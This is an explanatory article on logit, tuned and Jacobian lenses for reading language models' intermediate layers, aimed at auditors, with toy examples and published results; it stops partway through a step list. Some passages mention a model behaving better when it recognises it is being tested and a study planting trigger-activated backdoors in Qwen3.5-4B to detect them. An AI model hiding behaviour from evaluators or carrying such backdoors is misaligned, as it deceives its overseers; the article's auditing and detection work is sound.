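# Reading a language model's intermediate layers: what the logit lens and its successors can tell an auditor

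## How a model's prediction can be read at every layer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. It computes these probabilities in many stages, or layers, and only the last layer's result becomes the output. The earlier layers produce long lists of numbers that a person cannot read directly. A lens converts these numbers into scores for words, so that a researcher can follow a prediction as it forms. Researchers first used lenses to study how models work. Auditors, who check models for faults or hidden behaviour, now also use them to look for things that a model's answers leave out.

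The simplest lens is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It needs no training and can be written in one line of algebra, but following the algebra requires some knowledge of how a language model is built.

### From text to probabilities

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that nostalgebraist examined, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

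For each token in the input, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that a transformer keeps at each token position and updates at every layer. A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and then a small network called the multi-layer perceptron processes the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the residual stream. The state after any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

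After the last layer, three more operations produce the output. First, a final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the vector into one score per token. These scores are the "logits" in "logit lens". Finally, the softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, to give probabilities that add up to one.

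All this happens at every position in the text. The vector that began as the fifth token should end up as a prediction of the sixth. When the model generates text, only the prediction at the last position determines the next token, but an auditor can inspect the others too.

### Cutting the sum short

Because layers add, it is easy to write down what a lens leaves out. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, start from the step that a single layer takes. If $h_\ell$ is the state that enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the update that the layer computes from it, then

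$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Applying this step again and again up to the last layer, $L$, gives the model's final scores in terms of the state at any earlier point:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L} F_k(h_k)\Big]$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the final normalisation. The sum contains all the updates still to come. The logit lens sets that whole sum to zero and decodes what is left:

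$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}[h_\ell]$$

The derivation doesn't require the missing updates to be small, and at an early layer they may account for most of the final prediction. It does assume a transformer that normalises each layer's input rather than its output, which Belrose and colleagues report is by far the more common arrangement among leading models.

For example, suppose a toy model has two layers, a vocabulary of three words and a residual stream whose state is two numbers. The prompt is "The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun is", and we leave out normalisation to keep the sums short. The rows of the unembedding matrix are (2, 0) for "Mars", (0, 2) for "red" and (1, 1) for "the". We get a word's score by multiplying each number in its row by the matching number in the state and adding the results. After the first layer the state is (1.5, 0.5), so "Mars" scores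 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3.

| Point in the model | State | Scores: Mars, red, the | Probabilities: Mars, red, the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| After layer 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 3, 1, 2 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |
| After layer 2 | (0.5, 2) | 1, 4, 2.5 | 0.04, 0.79, 0.18 |

(Rounding explains why two of the rows do not add up to exactly one.)

The first layer adds (1, 0) and the second adds (−1, 1.5). A lens reading after layer 1 leaves out the second update and gives "Mars", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers call "Mars" an intermediate concept, something the model must work out on the way to its answer. The final answer, "red", ranks last after layer 1.

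The score for "the" also rises after layer 1, from 1 to 2, but only because its row overlaps with the row for "Mars". Whatever raises one score raises the other a little. The probability of "the" still falls, because the score for "Mars" rises by more. Real models have the same problem on a larger scale, since GPT-2 fits 50,257 word directions into 1,600 dimensions. A few words near the top of a reading may be there only because their directions are close to that of the word that matters.

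### Reading the grid

A readout is the ranked list of tokens that a lens gives at one layer and one position. Belrose and colleagues use the term "prediction trajectory" for the sequence of the lens's probability distributions at one position, from the first layer to the last. *Week 1*, the opening notes of a Northeastern University course on model internals, gives the example of the text "Miles Davis plays the". The top word changes with depth from "thing" to "jazz", then to "horn", which stays on top for two steps, and finally to "trumpet".

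Researchers draw a grid to show many trajectories at once. Each column is a position in the text and each row is a layer, usually with the first layer at the bottom. Each cell shows the top token of the readout at that position and layer. A reader can follow one prediction as it develops by reading up a column, or compare positions at the same depth by reading along a row. In nostalgebraist's version, the input tokens run along the bottom and the correct next tokens along the top. Colour shows the top token's score, and an outline marks every cell whose top token matches the model's final choice.

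A grid of top tokens leaves out every token ranked second or lower, so nostalgebraist drew a second kind of grid showing the rank, at every layer, of the token the model eventually chose. This grid can show, for example, that the token ranked fifth out of 50,257 at an earlier layer and so was already a strong candidate.

### What the first readings of GPT-2 found

For the main example in the 2020 post, nostalgebraist ran part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract through the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2. The readouts often passed through stages, although some positions skipped one. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and layers after that gave better guesses. By the middle layers, the model's final choice usually ranked near the top.

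Some of the early guesses were wrong but plausible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", intermediate layers predicted "oreceptor" (making "autoreceptor") before the model settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", they predicted "million". The correct word was "billion", but the model's final prediction was a comma. The predictions converge across layers on the model's final output, which may well be wrong.

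The post also gives two reasons why the method works. Layers add to a shared vector, which makes it easy for the model to keep the same coordinates throughout, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both reasons are plausible, but they cannot fully explain why the method works. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, had tried essentially the same technique a few months earlier on BERT, a model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. They found that the output layer could recover more than 80% of the input tokens from the intermediate layers of most of the models they tested. BERT-large was an exception. It did far worse in its early layers than the smaller BERT-base, although both have the same kind of additive connections, so Kao and colleagues concluded that the architecture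 alone does not guarantee a readable state.

GPT-2 also differed from BERT in that its intermediate readouts almost never resembled the input, the finding that most puzzled nostalgebraist. The resemblance seemed to vanish after the first layer, although one might expect the readouts to change gradually from looking like the input to looking like the output. The training task probably accounts for much of the contrast, since BERT learns to output the token at the same position and GPT-2 learns to output the next token. One reader of the post suggested that the change is sudden because the model's prediction rests on a single token until the first layer adds information from the rest of the text.

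It remained unclear how GPT-2 can copy a rare word if it does not retain the input. In the post's test text, one sentence said that when people say "plasma", they sometimes mean a state of matter. A second sentence repeated "when people say", with "plasma" due to come next. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the last few layers, even though the earlier phrase was there to copy. It was also unclear why some of the earliest readouts, such as "Garland", made no sense even as naive guesses.

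An addendum solved part of the puzzle. The original plots used KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare each layer with the final output. KL divergence does not behave like ordinary distance, so the plots were misleading when they seemed to show a jump away from the input followed by smooth progress toward the output. When nostalgebraist compared the layers with the input instead, the jump was still there but much smaller. Input tokens often stayed at ranks in the hundreds or thousands, fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000, and the first "plasma" was strikingly well preserved. Perhaps early layers keep surprising tokens for later use. But "G" and "PT", the two halves of "GPT", were not well preserved at their first appearance, and nostalgebraist did not explain the difference.

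### Three questions about one reading

In 2020 nostalgebraist described the logit lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step. The word covers three things that can differ: what someone can decode from the model's state at that step, what the model would output if it stopped there, and what the later layers use from that state.

A layer may still contain information when its logit lens output is unreadable. nostalgebraist imagined a model that does the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. The rotations lose no information, and anyone who knew them could undo them and read the state, but the logit lens would return gibberish. Later lenses try to correct for changes of this kind between layers.

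Barez and colleagues define the logit lens as revealing what the model would predict if computation ended at a given layer. This prediction is hypothetical, because ordinary training never makes a model stop halfway. In the toy model, stopping after layer 1 would produce "The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun is Mars". "Mars" may be an intermediate result that happens to be readable as a word, so this output doesn't show that the model first predicted "Mars" as the next word and then revised its prediction.

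The table also doesn't show whether later layers use that result. In the toy model, layer 2 might add (−1, 1.5) only when the first number in the state is greater than 1. It would then depend on "Mars", and removing "Mars" would change the answer. Alternatively, layer 2 might add (−1, 1.5) whatever the state is, because attention has picked up "colour" and "planet" directly from the prompt. In that case, nothing would depend on "Mars". Both versions produce the same numbers at every layer, so the only way to tell them apart is to change the state and see whether the output changes.

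The difference also appears in real models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 several tasks involving short passages whose language was never named in the text. When the passage was in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts of the Jacobian lens, a successor to the logit lens, whatever the task was. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model's state. The model now answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages. The model clearly had the language available when it continued the text, but the continuation did not depend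 on the part of the state that the lens was reading.

Northeastern's notes raise the same doubt about the well-known observation that some multilingual models' middle layers decode to English words when the models translate from French to Chinese. The models may be translating by way of English. Or the unembedding matrix, after training mostly on English text, may turn almost any vector into English words more readily than into words of other languages. A third possibility is that the middle layers do represent the English words, but the models don't use them to translate.

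### Why an auditor would look inside

Checking outputs is still the normal way to test a model, and it is fast and takes few resources. But different computations can lead to the same output. One model may solve a problem in a way that will work elsewhere, while another gets the same answers from a shortcut that happens to work on the test. Barez and colleagues add a more troubling case, in which a model's answers look fine because it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would.

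Gurnee and colleagues found direct evidence that a model can compute things that its output does not contain. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on the value of 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", the correct answer. In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the next piece of the word being copied. In similar trials without the instruction to think about something else, the target words almost never appeared, so their appearance was not just noise from the lens.

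The researchers in that experiment had asked for the arithmetic and knew what to look for, but auditors usually have less information. A second prompt from the same study, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", is closer to their situation. The model answers "8", and its intermediate layers show "spider", a word it was not asked to think about and never writes. An auditor who saw only the "8" could not tell whether the model had identified the animal or had merely learned a common association between webs and the number eight. The word "spider" in the middle layers favours the first explanation, but confirming it requires intervening on the state.

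## Choosing between the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

Whether a word like "spider" shows up in the middle layers depends partly on the lens. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compared two lenses on Google's open 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and the lower layers gave tentative next words such as "been" and "not". With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24. Since the model and prompt were the same, the difference came from how each lens turns a state into words.

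The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all end by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix. They differ in what they first do to the intermediate layer's state. The logit lens leaves it unchanged. The tuned lens applies a map trained to predict the model's final output. The Jacobian lens applies a matrix that measures how small changes in the state affect present and later outputs.

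### When layers use different coordinates

The logit lens works only if an intermediate layer stores a concept along the direction that the unembedding matrix uses for it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix. An earlier layer can use whatever directions suit the next computation, as in nostalgebraist's example of the rotated vectors.

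In the previous section's toy model, the state after layer 1 was (1.5, 0.5), which the logit lens decoded as "Mars". Suppose a second model does the same computation but stores the two numbers in the opposite order, as (0.5, 1.5). Its layer 2 swaps them back and then adds (−1, 1.5), so the final state is still (0.5, 2) and the answer is still "red". The logit lens does not undo the swap, so it scores (0.5, 1.5) as 1 for "Mars", 3 for "red" and 2 for "the". It therefore decodes the second model's state after layer 1 as "red" instead of "Mars".

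A matrix that swaps the coordinates corrects the reading:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\1.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The scores are now 3 for "Mars", 1 for "red" and 2 for "the", as in the original model.

"Red" happens to be the right answer, so a researcher could easily believe the uncorrected reading and might conclude that the model's prediction was already "red" after layer 1. Mismatched coordinates often produce gibberish, which alerts the researcher to a problem, but they can also produce a plausible but incorrect reading.

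### How the logit lens failed on older models

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues found failures of this kind in several open models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with nostalgebraist's modification, which kept the model's last layer and skipped only the layers before it. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word was often the input token in more than half the layers, whereas GPT-2's readouts had almost never resembled the input. Someone comparing the grids of two such models might therefore be comparing different kinds of information.

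Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens was biased even when its readouts looked sensible. Over a large amount of text, it gave some tokens much more probability than the model's final layer did, and others much less. To measure this bias, they averaged each token's probability over all positions, once for the lens and once for the final layer, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure, although one model is 75 times the size of the other.

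This bias is a problem for anyone who reads a prediction trajectory as a model revising its prediction. If a person responds rationally to evidence, nobody should be able to predict which way their beliefs will move next. But if the logit lens assigns too little probability to a set of common words at layer 10, their probability will predictably rise on average by the last layer, whatever the text is about. A steady rise in one word's probability may therefore show only that the lens is becoming less biased with depth.

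Belrose and colleagues also measured how much the layers' coordinates differ. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they calculated the covariance matrix of the states, which records how strongly each pair of numbers in the state varies together. The farther apart two layers were, the less their covariance matrices resembled each other. Two "rogue dimensions", numbers with far more variance than the rest, appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison, but the gradual drift remained after the researchers removed them. The final layer's covariance often differed sharply from that of the layers just before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it decodes every layer as if it were the last.

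### How to train a tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to correct both the bias and the drift. It puts an affine map, a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector, in front of the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer $\ell$ has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and its own constant vector $b_\ell$, called the bias term (a different sense of "bias" from the one above). The logit lens sets the remaining layers' updates to zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector to every state, leaving it out gives the unembedding matrix an input unlike anything it normally receives. The bias term fixes this by adding a typical value for those updates. The matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for the drift, and in the second toy model it would swap the coordinates.

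Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the following quantity as small as possible, where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own output distribution and the average runs over a large sample of text:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big]$$

The training target is the model's own prediction, right or wrong. A lens trained on the correct next words could improve its score by learning facts that the model had not learned, and its readouts would then be less informative about the model.

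The model's weights stay fixed during training. Belrose and colleagues start every map at the identity, so training begins from the plain logit lens. They use text from the model's pretraining validation set when it is available, and cut it into chunks of 2,048 tokens. Training takes 250 steps of gradient descent with momentum, with $2^{18}$ tokens per step, or about 66 million tokens. The learning rate starts at 1.0 and falls linearly, gradients have a maximum norm of 1, and the weight decay is 0.001. Each layer's matrix is square, with the same dimension as the residual stream. The researchers also tried learning a new unembedding matrix, which is far larger, but it needed more training and often predicted worse.

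On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias. A tuned-lens map for one layer usually also worked at neighbouring layers, with a modest loss of accuracy.

Auditors often have to examine a fine-tuned version of a public model, so it is useful to know whether a lens trained on the original still works. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, by combining the maps they had trained on LLaMA with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On general text, this borrowed lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On a set of assistant conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one pair of models from 2023 and measured only how well the lens predicted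 the output.

### How to build a Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. They measured how small changes to an intermediate state affect the final layer, to learn what that state makes a model likely to say, now or later in the text.

A small change to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ can affect the final state at that position and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. The Jacobian is the matrix that records these effects. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of the final state per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the intermediate state. Gurnee and colleagues take the mean of this matrix over every prompt $p$ in a collection of text, and over every pair of positions in which $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later:

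$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;t'}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial\,h^{(p)}_{\text{final}}[t']}{\partial\,h^{(p)}_{\ell}[t]}$$

To take a reading, they multiply the state by this matrix and decode the result as usual:

$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}[J_\ell h_\ell]\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity, this is the logit lens again, which gives anyone who writes their own code an easy check.

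The averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses the concept in that prompt. When someone asks for the colour of the fourth planet, strengthening "Mars" makes "red" more likely. In a news report about a space probe, the same change might make "Mars" itself more likely a few words later. These uses vary between prompts, so averaging over many unrelated prompts leaves mostly the general tendency.

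Including later positions matters too. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, uses the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" as soon as it reaches "Jordan", but "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, so a lens based only on the next word may miss it. According to the review, versions of the J-lens limited to the present position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests, so most of the measured gain comes from later positions. The limited versions reportedly still gave clearer readouts in earlier layers, but the tests would mostly miss this because they count a concept as found if it appears at any layer.

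Gurnee and colleagues fitted their lens on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, from text resembling the model's training data. Each sequence requires one forward pass and one backward pass for every dimension of the residual stream. A backward pass computes derivatives, and each one fills in one row of the Jacobian at every layer. For a model with 3,584 dimensions, such as Qwen2.5-7B, 1,000 sequences would take about 3.6 million backward passes, although software can run many of them together.

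An auditor can reduce the computation needed to fit a J-lens. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens beat the other two lenses with as few as 10 sequences, and more data brought only modest gains. The Qwen2.5-7B lens in *jspace-lenses*, a set of files on Hugging Face, was fitted by estimating the matrices from 32 random projections instead of calculating every row. For many open models, an auditor can download a lens. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced ready-made lenses for 12 models on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals. Taking a reading then requires one extra matrix multiplication. Fitting a new lens requires the model's weights, so for a closed model only the developer, or someone with the developer's permission, can do it.

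The formula leaves several choices open. Gurnee and colleagues stopped one layer short of the end because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. They also tried holding attention patterns fixed, using only the current position or only later ones, and taking medians instead of means. The results were similar, though stopping one layer early and taking means helped slightly in finding intermediate concepts.

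Petrowitsch and colleagues also noticed that the published code adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and that it skips the first 16 positions of each sequence. For sequences of equal length, adding instead of averaging changes the matrix only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes. The code skips the early positions because they attract a lot of attention regardless of content and have unusual statistics. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from skipping them in Sonnet 4.5, but the choice can matter a great deal in other models. In *J-Lens*, a blog post about tests on the smallest GPT-2, the typical rank of the model's chosen next token in early layers was 8,320 with no positions skipped, 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped. Anyone who reports a J-lens reading should say how they fitted the lens.

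### Comparing the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known intermediate concept, always a single token. The sets cover two-step factual questions, questions in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets, misspelled words, and passages that suggest something without naming it. In one such passage from *R-lens*, a later post with similar sets for open models, a woman can no longer buy groceries without strangers whispering and holding up their phones, and the intermediate concept is "fame".

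For each prompt, the researchers chose one position in advance and looked for the concept there. They counted the concept as recovered at $k$ if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. Pass@k is the fraction of concepts recovered at $k$. For example, if the best ranks for four concepts are 1, 3, 8 and 200, then pass@1 is 0.25, pass@5 is 0.5 and pass@10 is 0.75. They summarized each lens's results as the area under the curve of pass@k against the logarithm of $k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

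The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the factual questions and the suggestive passages, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall. It recovered almost nothing from the suggestive passages and the couplets because it mostly shows the next token, which at the chosen position in those two sets was a full stop or a line break.

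The individual readouts show what each lens gets wrong. One prompt was the toy example's question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" at about the same depths, but below layer 58 it also gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" further down the list at some layers.

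The logit lens did well on some prompts. In the 3² − 2 task described earlier, it showed "nine" and then "seven", as the J-lens did, and missed only the "arithmetic" and "math" that the J-lens showed first. On a protein sequence and a face drawn in keyboard characters, however, the J-lens gave a coherent series of concepts while the logit lens gave mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens "a very useful tool" in practice. They say the tuned lens has not given them any useful signal beyond what the other two provide.

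The ranking changed when the researchers measured how closely each lens matched the model's final output. The tuned lens was the closest at every depth, while the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. All three converged in the last few layers, where every lens shows the next token.

The J-lens's inventors designed these tests, which suit it because they score a lens on finding concepts that the model has not said, and that is what the J-lens is for. A lens also scores the same whether it shows a concept at one layer or at twenty, and irrelevant words around the concept don't lower its score. An auditor who does not know the right word in advance has to sort through those words, so a high pass@k is weak evidence that a lens is easy to use on an unfamiliar transcript.

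### Why the best predictor misses the intermediate steps

A tuned lens learns to match the final output, so it gains nothing by showing "Mars" at a layer where "red" is already predictable. The second toy model makes this exact. Suppose its layer 2 swaps the two numbers and adds (−1, 1.5) on every input. A tuned lens can then match the final output perfectly by learning the swap as its matrix and (−1, 1.5) as its bias term, which makes it a copy of layer 2. The J-lens contains only the swap, because adding a constant has no effect on a derivative. After layer 1, where the stored state is (0.5, 1.5), the three lenses give the following results:

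| Lens | Vector that it decodes | Scores: Mars, red, the | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | (0.5, 1.5) | 1, 3, 2 | red |
| Tuned | (0.5, 2) | 1, 4, 2.5 | red |
| Jacobian | (1.5, 0.5) | 3, 1, 2 | Mars |

Both the logit lens and the tuned lens give "red", but the logit lens does so by accident, because it decodes the numbers in the wrong order, while the tuned lens does so because it has learned to perform layer 2's computation in advance.

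Something similar happened in Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave very different readouts, yet the directions they assigned to the same word were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean identical directions). The difference between the readouts almost disappeared when Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's bias term, a constant added to every state. At these depths, the matrix had almost no effect, and the tuned lens's better predictions came from the bias. The bias presumably reflects which words the model tends to predict in general. It improves the average score, but because it is the same for every prompt, it cannot show what the model is doing with a particular one.

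The matrix can also add concepts that the model has yet to compute. If states that contain "Mars" are often followed by "red" in the training text, a matrix that maps "Mars" to "red" will improve the lens's score. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains the contrast with the J-lens as one between regression and a Jacobian. Regression, which fits the best line through observed data, predicts what the model will probably represent at the final layer from what it represents now, and the prediction includes such related concepts. A Jacobian measures what the model would become more likely to say if one concept were very slightly stronger, and a change that small sets off little further computation.

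This account needs a qualification, because an average Jacobian and a regression can be the same thing. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the average final state at present and later positions as a function $f$ of the intermediate state $h$. Using a result known as Stein's lemma, they show that if $h$ follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

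$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The left side is the average Jacobian and the right side is the least-squares regression slope, so the two methods can disagree only where the assumptions fail. Gurnee and colleagues, who apply the same lemma to another of their lenses, note that real states are not Gaussian and that a model's output depends on more than one state. The second point explains much of the tuned lens's behaviour. The word "planet" in the prompt can influence both the state at a later position and the final answer. The regression slope includes the whole resulting correlation between that state and the answer, while a Jacobian holds the rest of the input fixed and measures only the influence that passes through the state.

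An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues also gives some support to this explanation. They built a "template lens" for concepts that span several tokens. Like the tuned lens, it fits a linear predictor of the output, and it too sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers.

### Tests on open models

Outside researchers have since tried the J-lens on several open models, and most of their results agree with Anthropic's main finding that the J-lens shows intermediate concepts in the middle layers that the logit lens misses or shows only later. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, reports the largest direct comparison, which used Anthropic's six prompt sets on Qwen3.5-0.8B. The J-lens beat the logit lens on all six, scoring 0.781 against 0.432 on misspelled words. Qwen3.5-0.8B has fewer than a billion parameters, so the advantage does not seem to require a model anywhere near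 the size of Claude. The Gemma experiment with the spider gave a similar result, but it used only one prompt.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) extends the comparison to models that pass a state through the same layers several times. The models were given a description of a boot hitting a sphere that avoided the word "ball". In one model, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54 at a middle layer, where the logit lens gave fragments of punctuation at around 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word everywhere, though weakly, and the J-lens mainly made it stand out more. How much the J-lens adds seems to depend on how far a model's intermediate coordinates are from its final ones.

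The blog post that tested the J-lens on GPT-2 reports a failed replication. On the smallest GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. On the next size up, it did better at only one of 23 layers, by a single rank. But the post measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, and Anthropic's researchers had reported that the J-lens does badly on that measure. The post didn't test how well the lenses reveal intermediate concepts. GPT-2 is also the model on which the logit lens has always worked best.

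The J-lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead, which is harder to dismiss because its formula includes effects on later positions. The author, a self-described beginner, first fitted the lens on only 30 sequences, but refitting it on 150 barely changed the result. The J-lens may add little on models this small and old, or predicting the actual next few tokens may be a poor test of a lens that averages over many possible continuations.

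Researchers disagree more about the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found J-lens readouts noisy and mostly uninterpretable in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, and suggested that words the model is ready to say form only in later layers. *R-lens* argues that much of the noise comes from the method. Calculating a Jacobian from an early layer means working backwards through nearly the whole model, and errors can build up. The R-lens limits this build-up by treating some parts of each layer, such as the scaling factor in the normalisation, as constants during the backward pass, with almost no extra computation. With the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14.

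The R-lens outperformed the J-lens on every model tested except the smallest of each of two types, and its lead was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. So finding no readable word in an early layer is weak evidence that the model has not yet represented the concept. Yan and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion mathematically. On Qwen3-8B, the errors from replacing curved functions with straight lines and from non-Gaussian states were both largest in the early layers and shrank toward the output.

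Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the effect that the J-lens averages. When they kept only the strongest 20% of pairs, an intermediate concept reached the top ten in an average of 22.1 places in the grid, up from 18.7, across Anthropic's six tasks. But on the two-step factual questions, the number fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4. They describe the work as unfinished.

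Petrowitsch and colleagues used lenses for a task closer to auditing. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to contain backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, and tried to identify each behaviour by decoding the difference between the fine-tuned model's weights and the original's. In 10 of 12 settings, the J-lens gave the target word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did. But when they combined all the layers into one list, the J-lens rarely helped, because it also raised the same unrelated words at many layers. A refined version, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, beat the logit lens in all 12 settings. It divides states into eight clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate concepts in a set of practice questions. Because it learns from these questions, its scores on similar tests may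 overstate its accuracy, but the backdoors were unrelated to the questions. When Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded differences between the two models' states instead of their weights, neither the J-lens nor the J++-lens was consistently better than the logit lens.

None of these tests on open models included the tuned lens, so the evidence that it performs poorly on intermediate concepts comes from Anthropic's experiments with its own models. The reasons for that poor performance should apply to other models too.

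### Which lens for which question

According to Barez and colleagues, the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate which token the model will predict next, whereas the J-lens describes how the current state influences outputs. For most audits, the logit lens is a sensible first step because it takes minutes to set up, and clear words in the later layers may be enough. If it shows only fragments in the middle layers, or if the auditor is looking for something that isn't in the model's output, the J-lens is the better choice. Its directions also had larger effects when Gurnee and colleagues used them to change a model's state. The tuned lens is worth training when the auditor wants to study the model's coming output. None of the three has a direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write.

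| Question | Lens | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the model predict if it stopped at this layer? | Logit lens | Access to the model's states and unembedding matrix; no fitting | Gibberish or plausible wrong words where a layer uses different coordinates |
| How early can one predict the model's final output from its state? | Tuned lens | Training on tens of millions of tokens, or a lens from the base model | Shows the answer in place of the steps toward it; the bias term can supply sensible words for any prompt |
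| Which unspoken concepts is the model working with in its middle layers? | Jacobian lens | Backward passes on 10 to 1,000 short texts, or a ready-made lens | Unrelated words in the readout; poor at predicting the next token |
| Does a concept already appear in the early layers? | R-lens | The same as the Jacobian lens, with a modified backward pass | Few independent tests so far; no advantage on the smallest models |

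## Taking a reading: layers, positions, words and baselines

Even a short prompt produces hundreds of readouts, one for each layer at each position. An auditor has to decide which to read and which words would answer the question, preferably before seeing any readouts.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares two versions of a message in which a user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and says that "all my pain is gone". One version gives a standard dose of 1,000 mg and the other a dangerous 8,000 mg. On the word "is", before the model had reached the user's request, the J-lens readout of a Claude model contained "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the standard dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose.

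A reading like this takes eight steps:

1. State a question that the reading could answer either way. Here, the question is whether the model judges the dose dangerous while it is still reading.
2. Fix the exact prompt, and write a matched version that differs only in the thing of interest.
3. Run the model and save the residual stream after each layer.
4. Apply the lens's own matrix, if it has one, then the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix.
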